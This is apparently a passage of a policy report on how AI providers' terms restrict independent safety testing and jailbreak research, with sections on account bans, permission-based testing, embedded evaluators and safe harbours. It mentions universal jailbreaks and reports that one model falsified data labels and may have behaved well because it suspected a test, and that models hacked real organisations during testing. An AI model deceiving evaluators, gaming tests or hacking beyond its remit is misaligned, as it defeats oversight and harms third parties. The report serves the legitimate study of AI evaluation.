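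Longpre and colleagues also knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public interest research. Midjourney did this most often. The paper omits most details to keep the researchers anonymous. It describes only the case of Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned and a co-author of the paper. Suspensions without refunds quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts. Outsiders can't check the other cases or find out how many there were.

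The evidence on deterrence comes from informal discussions among a group of researchers and their colleagues. The group reported that many researchers began a type of test only after seeing what happened to the first people who tried it. Some might choose milder attacks, or study text instead of more provocative images. Others might share a flaw only with close contacts because they didn't know whether they could safely publish it. The group emailed OpenAI to ask what research its usage policy exempted, but nobody replied.

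Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is skewed because it leaves out people who were too worried to do the research at all. That would make the problem look smaller than it is. But the participants were also campaigning for legal and technical protection, and people with bad experiences are more likely to join such a campaign, which would make the problem look bigger. The discussions are good evidence that the rules deterred some people, but they don't show how many.

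An open letter accompanied the paper in March 2024. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the letter focused on proprietary models, especially those with millions of users. It requested legal protection for good-faith research and independent reviewers to decide which researchers get access, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, which shows widespread concern among experts but not that any of them had abandoned a study.

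### Evidence since 2024

Several later publications accept that the rules deter research but add little new evidence. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, summarise the 2024 assessment and some changes that followed it. They note that many AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but had kept this promise unevenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes "suppressive effects" from companies' terms, but relies on earlier work. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), also citing earlier sources, adds that developers have targeted some AI researchers over their work and that some researchers have been told to redact their findings.

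*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five companies prohibited abuse of their platforms, and this often included breaching guardrails. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit independent research into how easily people can breach them. They also had trouble working out which of Google's several documents applied to a given product. They studied only the documents and left interviews with affected researchers to future work.

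Some researchers provide more direct evidence by explaining in their papers why they left certain models out. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines how much the results of jailbreaks vary when they are repeated. It covers only open-weight models because jailbreak tests on proprietary ones "would likely violate the terms of service". For the same reason, it does not use GPT-5.2 to grade the answers. The paper therefore leaves open whether its results apply to models such as GPT-4o and Claude, which have stronger safety training and additional filters.

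*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) studies how the instructions given to red-teamers affect what they find. The researchers included only models they could attack under a licence or with institutional authorisation, and all five were open-weight. This restriction doesn't show whether they would have chosen hosted models if the terms had allowed it.

Researchers may also prefer open models for scientific reasons. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating and comparing models, because their developers disclose too little about them. We therefore can't treat every study of an open model as a sign of deterrence. *The Great Pretender* is better evidence because it gives the terms of service as a reason.

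The best-documented recent account bans concern people who used a model to study something other than the model itself. OpenAI apologized to one of them, log4j, and restored the account after 11 days, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report. Providers can evidently correct a mistaken ban, but log4j's case had attracted a lot of public attention, and an unknown graduate student might have waited longer.

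### What published studies can't reveal

Many researchers test closed models despite the rules. *aiXamine* (2026) reports more than 5,000 tests on 121 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) used about 200,000 API calls, some to GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Those experiments ran between February and May 2026, months after OpenAI banned unsolicited safety testing. Some research groups may have had permission they did not mention, but it seems unlikely that all did.

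In 2024, Longpre and colleagues likewise wrote that many researchers were nervous about red-teaming OpenAI's models but that enforcement was "often lax". OpenAI's models were among the most studied, partly because they were powerful, popular and easy to access through the API.

The rules have clearly not stopped outside testing, but they could still have a chilling effect, where people avoid legitimate work for fear of the consequences. A doctoral student who drops a jailbreaking study because a supervisor is worried about the lab's account publishes no paper on it. If the student switches to an open model, the paper gets published, but readers learn less about the products most people use. A researcher may also avoid the most dangerous subjects or delay reporting a flaw. The published literature comes from people who went ahead, so it can't show how much work others gave up. The number of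 studies could rise even while the rules deter many people, because far more people now do research on AI.

A survey of social media researchers suggests what better evidence would look like. In November 2023, a few months after X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Ars Technica reported that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit (cited in Longpre and colleagues). A similar survey about AI models would need to include people who had abandoned or changed a project, as well as those who had published.

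Another approach would be to compare studies from before and after a rule changed. If studies of harmless-looking safety questions moved from GPT models to Claude after OpenAI's ban took effect, that would suggest the ban deterred research on GPT models. The comparison would have to allow for changes in price and popularity, which also affect which models researchers test.

The evidence so far shows that the rules change some studies. They probably have little effect on ordinary jailbreak research on popular models, since so much of it is published. The effect could be much larger for research on subjects such as weapons or sexual images, where a provider is more likely to ban the researcher's account.

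### The case against the rules

The argument against the rules depends on four claims:

1. Outsiders find flaws that a company's own staff miss.
2. Finding those flaws requires conduct that the policies forbid.
3. Enforcement at the provider's discretion deters careful people more than attackers.
4. Access by permission does not fill the gap.

Outsiders bring knowledge that a company's staff may lack. Longpre and colleagues mention a 2023 study that jailbroke GPT-4 using languages with little training data. *TukaBench* (2026) also tests jailbreaks in African languages, on 13 models. A safety team that works mostly in English could easily overlook such weaknesses. Outsiders can also compare rival companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the safeguards of two leading models held up against every common attack it tried, while two other companies'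 models failed repeatedly.

When outsiders publish a flaw, the company's staff may already have known about it and decided that fixing it was too expensive or would make the model refuse too many harmless requests. Even then, the public learns something the company had not disclosed. The claim is well supported if it means that outsiders find flaws that companies have neither fixed nor made public. There is less evidence on whether the companies' own staff knew about those flaws.

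Whether researchers have to break the rules to find a flaw depends on the flaw. Testing whether a safeguard withstands an attack requires attacking it, which OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid without permission. But researchers can also find serious flaws without an attack. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, "without jailbreaking". *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* also left the providers' default safety settings on.

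The claim about forbidden conduct therefore holds for jailbreaks but not for safety research in general. OpenAI's ban is broader, so the claim also holds for almost any uninvited safety test of an OpenAI model.

Careful researchers have more to lose from a ban than attackers do, so the risk of one affects them more. They publish under their own names, often share an account with colleagues and need it for other projects. According to Klyman and colleagues, some research organisations also carry out legal or institutional reviews, and a provider's terms may put the reviewers off. Attackers face no such review and can prepare for a ban by opening many accounts, as the operators behind the distillation campaigns against Claude did.

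Cybersecurity is an imperfect parallel. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that restrictions aimed at malicious hackers now hinder legitimate defenders too. Those restrictions include filters, which can block a prompt regardless of who sends it. A contractual ban has less effect on people willing to break it, so the burden probably falls even more on careful researchers. On the other hand, lax enforcement means that many researchers who go ahead are never penalized, and attackers have to spend time and money replacing banned accounts. It is plausible that the rules hinder careful researchers more than attackers, but this evidence doesn't show how much more.

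Permission helps only the researchers who get it, and even they may not be able to run the tests they want. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its programmes. Other applicants might hear nothing back.

In January 2025, an outside team tested OpenAI's o3-mini before its release. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) reports that the system rejected a large share of the team's test prompts as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model. The team could not turn this filtering off and counted the rejected prompts as safe, so the results describe OpenAI's whole system and reveal less about the model itself.

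That may still be a useful test, because ordinary users also face the whole system, but it would not show what the model might do if someone got past the first filter. Providers have expanded their access programmes since these accounts appeared, so the gap may now be smaller. It probably has not closed, because a provider that chooses its own testers can still leave out its harshest critics.

### The case for the rules

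Providers can reply that testers and attackers look alike in the logs, that attackers would claim any exception open to everyone, and that successful attacks spread. Providers also have to answer for harm people do with their models.

A log usually records what someone asked but not why. This became a serious problem for Anthropic in June 2026, when a report of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 reached the White House. Willison (2026) quotes a security expert who had seen the report and said the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests". Attackers can send such requests too. Klyman and colleagues accept that distinguishing researchers from malicious users could be a difficulty for the protection they propose.

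Verification programmes such as Anthropic's solve part of this problem, but they don't solve it when a genuine researcher's purpose is in doubt. The logs are therefore a good reason not to trust anonymous accounts with dangerous requests, but a weaker reason to refuse researchers who are willing to identify themselves.

Attackers would try to exploit a research exception. The extortionist in Anthropic's September 2026 report already claimed to be collecting bug bounties. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on conduct, such as reporting a flaw promptly and avoiding harm, so merely claiming to be a researcher would not be enough.

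That answer is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account bans. A court can look at the person's conduct afterwards, and criminals probably don't worry much about breach of contract. But if a provider waits to see whether someone reports a jailbreak before banning them, an attacker may already have the instructions for a weapon. Cohere permits adversarial attacks, which shows that a provider can offer an open exception, but its experience may not apply to companies whose models are more capable and attract more attackers.

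There is good evidence that attacks spread. Timm and colleagues took most of the techniques in their tests from published papers, public code and online communities. Providers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, but attackers can adapt the underlying ideas. Findings from testers with deeper access can do more damage if they leak. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that such testers might learn weaknesses in a provider's filters that would help adversaries, or misuse their access.

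But a ban on testing does little about techniques that are already public, and it may lead fewer people to report them. Careful researchers can also limit the danger. Timm and colleagues left sensitive details out of their public report and sent the companies a full version first. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* cuts off its example of a harmful answer before the important steps, and promises to notify the models' developers before any release of the data. The risk that attacks will spread justifies rules on publishing them more clearly than it justifies a ban on finding them.

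Tests can cause harm directly, too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in summer 2026 that their models had hacked into real organisations during standard pre-release tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also had an incident and began to restrict its test agents' internet access. Amateurs can lose control of an experiment just as these professional testers did.

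Still, these incidents provide little evidence about tests run through an ordinary account. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains that the companies remove some safeguards when they test hacking abilities. Ordinary customers can't remove those safeguards. The tests were also authorised, so a ban on unauthorised testing would not have prevented the incidents. A rule requiring testers to isolate dangerous experiments would address the problem more directly.

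A failed safeguard can have serious consequences for a provider. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised security concerns about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, centred on a jailbreak. On 12 June, the White House ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by pausing access for all users. Anthropic later reached an agreement with the government and restored public access to Fable, with a new safeguard that it said would also reject some "benign requests". Defenders therefore lost a useful tool for a time and got back a more restrictive version.

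This gives Anthropic a strong reason to care about jailbreaks, but not necessarily to forbid people to look for them. The weakness would have existed whether or not anyone reported it, and a private report from a friendly tester might have let Anthropic fix it first. Alex Stamos, an executive at the AI security company Corridor, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues more broadly that the hacking abilities American companies try to restrict also exist in other models.

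A provider may also want to avoid embarrassment. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists damage to a company's reputation among the risks of giving evaluators more access. That business concern is understandable, but it is a poor justification for a ban, because the public has an interest in learning about the flaws that would embarrass the provider.

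### Which rules the evidence supports

The providers' arguments are strongest where an answer could help someone cause mass casualties. A request for help with a biological weapon is dangerous whoever sends it, and a provider can't safely wait for the user to explain. It seems reasonable to require people to identify themselves and agree on conditions before they try to jailbreak a model for such information, even though this will deter some good researchers.

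Those arguments hardly apply to a bias audit or a few plain questions about medicine doses. Such tests do not reveal a way past any safeguard, and if a model gives dangerous advice in reply to an ordinary question, any user could receive it. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing is therefore the hardest of these rules to defend. Many studies have appeared since it took effect, so OpenAI seems to tolerate much of this research. That tolerance limits the harm, though cautious researchers may still obey the ban. It also makes it harder to see why OpenAI needs such a broad ban.

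The evidence is weakest on whether a wider exception for research would lead to more misuse. Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits would outweigh the risks but concede that the question needs more empirical study. Providers hold much of the relevant data. They could publish how many suspended users appealed by saying they were doing research, how many of those appeals succeeded, and how often that claim turned out to be false.

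## Testing by permission

A provider can authorise a test that its policy would otherwise forbid. Anthropic's circumvention clause applies only to people without "prior authorization", and OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing doesn't cover tests that OpenAI commissions. Authorised evaluators work on terms agreed with the provider and can often do much more than a customer, such as question a model that has no safeguards. In return, the provider chooses the testers, limits what they examine and usually has some say over what they publish.

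How much control the provider keeps depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Access | Bans lifted | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned red-teaming | A model or feature, often before release | Safety testing and circumvention, for the project | Often confidential |
| Invitation-only bounty | One safeguard or set of questions | The same, for the agreed target | Often confidential |
| Researcher access programme | Public models, with free credits | None automatically | Mostly up to the researcher |
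| Testing before release | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | Those that would block the agreed tests | Provider may review and approve |
| Embedded evaluation | Internal models, records and staff | Those that would block the agreed work | Evaluator decides, subject to redactions |

### Red-teamers, bounties and research credits

OpenAI started its Red Teaming Network in September 2023 and pays members for particular projects. It told applicants that members could still publish their own research, but that red-teaming projects often involved non-disclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely. The public may therefore learn of a flaw found in these projects only if OpenAI chooses to describe it.

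OpenAI also asks specialists to judge how dangerous a model is, and treats this as separate from red-teaming. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel that tried its own biology scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, however harmful. The panel scored how much the model would help an expert compared with a novice. Independent testers could not run this experiment on ChatGPT without first bypassing its safeguards.

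A bounty pays for attacks on a particular safeguard. In August 2024, Anthropic invited researchers to attack one it had not yet released, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to a wide range of dangerous questions. About 180 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding one. In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a later version, and one person found a universal jailbreak within a week. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the later version refused far fewer harmless questions, which may have made it easier to defeat. Still, they are a reason to doubt that an invited group will find every weakness.

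OpenAI's 2025 bounty on GPT-5's biology safeguards offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants needed an invitation or a successful application, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. The agreement therefore covered the fact that a safeguard had failed, as well as any instructions on making a weapon, for which confidentiality is easy to justify.

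Researcher access programmes let researchers choose their own questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given free API credits to academics and others who apply, and OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000 per project. Recipients use the same models as other customers, and neither company's usage policy exempts them, so a group that wants to study jailbreaks would still be wise to get written authorisation. Similarly, the verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences relax filters but do not permit anyone to jailbreak the model.

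### Testing before release

OpenAI has given outside organisations early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered subjects such as hacking, laboratory planning and deception. Organisations working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model with and without safeguards, and several others could read its reasoning. The team that tested o3-mini in January 2025 did not have this kind of access.

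OpenAI offers to pay all of these testers, though some decline, and payment does not depend on the results. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It has approved several, including METR's report on GPT-5.

The sample contract terms that OpenAI published are more restrictive than this summary suggests. They make output confidential if it comes from a version that the public cannot use at the time of publication. A company is unlikely ever to release a helpful-only model, so the results from testing one, which are the most revealing, could stay confidential long after the product goes on sale. One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, which could prevent testers from explaining the limits they worked under. Another ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

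Government institutes also test models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as examples of deeper access. AISI focuses on misuse, effects on society and models that act autonomously. A company can drop a contractor more easily than a government institute, which can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons. But *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that outside access in general still depends on the developer's discretion.

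Evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In February 2026, Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6.

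More days would help, but they would come too late in the process. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. These risks can also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every copy of the model. Apollo cites an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face that arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

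### METR's staff at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, ideally with access comparable to an employee's. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced models, had been moving towards this arrangement for some time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier projects.

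Anthropic went further on 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

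Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but kept a right to require narrow redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, which allowed Anthropic to block a report entirely, and they saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic did not redact anything, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The veto still mattered, because readers would not normally find out about a review that a company had blocked.

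On 5 November, METR published the main findings from its work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, so the work had begun before the announcement. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

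METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An outsider with an API account could test each released model but could not see most of the evidence behind this estimate.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI as speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was therefore defensible but gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two.

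This affected a safety decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still give its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list much of what was missing.

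That right to describe the gaps is valuable because it lets readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust, but they still can't check those conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this reliance on trust is a serious weakness because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. If experts don't yet agree on how to interpret the evidence, one evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for letting others examine it. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

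### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a set of smaller projects.

| Assessor | Subject | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
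| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model from that run, with samples of its behaviour and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one that is internal |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Use of Goodfire's tools to analyse model internals |

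Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

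Transluce has editorial control, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because access to unreleased models is one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company. An unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside management will see those findings.

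Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that does not resolve them, Transluce can go to the committee directly, but it has no outside arbitrator to appeal to.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. This rule protects against mistakes and gossip, but it could also exclude an engineer's private warning that a monitoring system does not work as described.

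OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, which gives the company time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. Its protocol includes disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", presumably to limit staff moving between the assessors and the company.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access, and Mowshowitz argues that these agreements fall short of that promise. Transluce confirms this for its own project, calling its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

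### Standards for independence

Until recently each evaluator negotiated terms more or less alone. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has tried to set a common minimum. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from September with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce. They ask companies to:

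- choose evaluators that they do not own, govern or have other significant business with
- embed several organisations with different expertise
- let evaluators publish findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions on specified grounds
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including through lawsuits or loss of funding
- give them the access of senior staff who do comparable work

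The access OpenAI gives Transluce clearly fails the last of these conditions, and OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models looks broader than the redactions the letter allows. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to what the signatories want, but the amount of missing evidence shows how much a company can remove on intellectual property grounds alone.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps clients deploy AI. In December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude, so a critical evaluation of Claude could hurt Accenture's sales.

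Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests some independence. But the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work.

The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, that evaluators can use to disclose the conditions they worked under. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises it for leaving large gaps. AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the provider or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are about to join. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, and METR could still answer no. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures.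 The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman's other main objection is that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company, even if no money changes hands. This would be harder to fix with a better checklist. Outside funding makes evaluators less financially dependent on the companies they test, and METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund paid for by the leading companies, because donations are unpredictable. Neither kind of funding would help an evaluator if a company declined to renew its access. Preventing that would probably require a longer contract or a legal duty to admit evaluators.

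### Whether permission can replace independent testing

Testing by permission is plainly better for some questions. Prompting through an ordinary account could not have revealed the difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports, and it will not show what happened during OpenAI's largest training run. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, an evaluator who can read its reasoning and training records has a much better chance of noticing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least quarterly, which would be a large improvement on three days before a release or a six-week pilot.

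The evaluators do not claim that their work is enough. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR has far more access now, but it still calls its work at Anthropic an assessment. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter call embedded evaluation a complement to wider access for independent researchers, and Transluce agrees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

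Few people can test models by permission. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI each have six members, whereas more than 350 people signed the 2024 letter asking for protection for independent testers. A small team also lacks the variety of languages and professions that helps outsiders find flaws. Companies could embed more evaluators, but each one would add costs and might leak secrets.

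The provider also has a large influence on which questions outside assessors examine. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims, or build confidence in them, "where appropriate". Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this model, since it will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. Apollo may well find these important claims false, but somebody also has to look for problems that neither party thought to list.

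All four of OpenAI's first projects concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of them examines whether ChatGPT gives some groups of patients worse medical advice, or what it tells a 14-year-old about extreme dieting. Anyone with an account can investigate these questions, and inside access would add little to the initial findings. If OpenAI strictly enforced its ban on unsolicited safety testing, such tests would happen only when OpenAI asked for them.

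## Safe harbours for good-faith testing

A provider can also offer a safe harbour, in which it publishes conditions for testing and promises not to punish anyone who meets them. Researchers then don't have to wait for the provider to select them. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend or restrict the researcher's account.

Neither safe harbour is enough alone. A legal safe harbour does not stop a provider from closing an account halfway through a study, as Longpre and colleagues point out, and providers close accounts far more often than they sue. With only a technical safe harbour, the researcher keeps the account but doesn't know whether the company will take legal action once the press reports the findings.

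### The model from software security

Safe harbours come from software security, where they are part of coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and keeps it secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, while the company writes a patch. They can then publish it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the role of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports since 1988 and arranges fixes when a flaw affects several companies.

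A safe harbour gives people who find vulnerabilities a reason to report them. GitHub, for example, treats research that follows its bug bounty rules as "authorized" under the CFAA and the DMCA, and exempts it from some of its site policies.

The promise covers only good-faith research, which HackerOne defines in almost the same way as the Justice Department's charging policy. Under both definitions, researchers must take care to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety, and extortion does not count as good faith.

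In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) contrast this routine with the ad hoc reporting of AI harms, and argue that machine learning needs its own version. One reason is that a promise about "security flaws" may not cover harmful outputs, because they are not break-ins.

When one company's model has a flaw, other companies' models often have it too, because companies train similar designs on similar data. A researcher who reports the flaw to only one company leaves the others exposed. If the researcher publishes after that company has fixed its model, attackers learn a method that still works on the other models.

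There may also be no patch. Google keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme partly because it thinks fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper, who works at the research training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, disagree. They say developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. That may well be true of attacks with a recognisable pattern, but it would not help a model that knows too little of a language to give safe advice in it.

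### The 2024 proposal

In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues drafted both promises as text a company could adopt. Under the legal promise, the company would make no claim under section 1201, would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, and would waive any terms of service that forbade it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

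In return, researchers would:

- test only the systems the company had listed
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users
- stop, report and delete their copies if they came across other people's data.

The proposal covers any behaviour that the usage policy disallows, so it would protect jailbreaking as well as the search for security flaws. Researchers could also defend their work in court, so the company would not be the only judge of good faith. The proposal would not protect anyone from criminal charges, which a company cannot waive. In some countries it is a crime to ask an image model for certain pictures, whatever the purpose.

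The technical safe harbour is harder to design because a provider must decide immediately how to handle a suspicious account, without waiting for a court to examine the evidence. One option is for universities, government bodies or non-profits to vet researchers in advance and give them access through the institution's API keys. The institution would answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Under this proposal, the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing and data with researchers, would help select the institutions, to keep companies from choosing only friendly partners.

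The other option relies on registration and appeals:

1. Researchers register a project with the provider, giving their names, institution, API key, timeline and any sensitive topics.
2. If the provider's software flags an account, staff look for a registration. If there isn't one, they may suspend the account.
3. If there is one, they check that the institution is a recognised one, that the prompts fit the stated topics and dates, and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
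4. If they are still worried, they may suspend the account, but they must give the institution or the project's supervisor their reasons.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who applies published criteria within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

Registration would show who is asking and why, which is much of the information missing from a log. It looks a little like asking permission, but the company would promise not to limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. The main weakness is the requirement to be affiliated with a recognised institution. The artist Reid Southen might not have met it, and neither might a freelance journalist who checks what chatbots tell teenagers about dieting.

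### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

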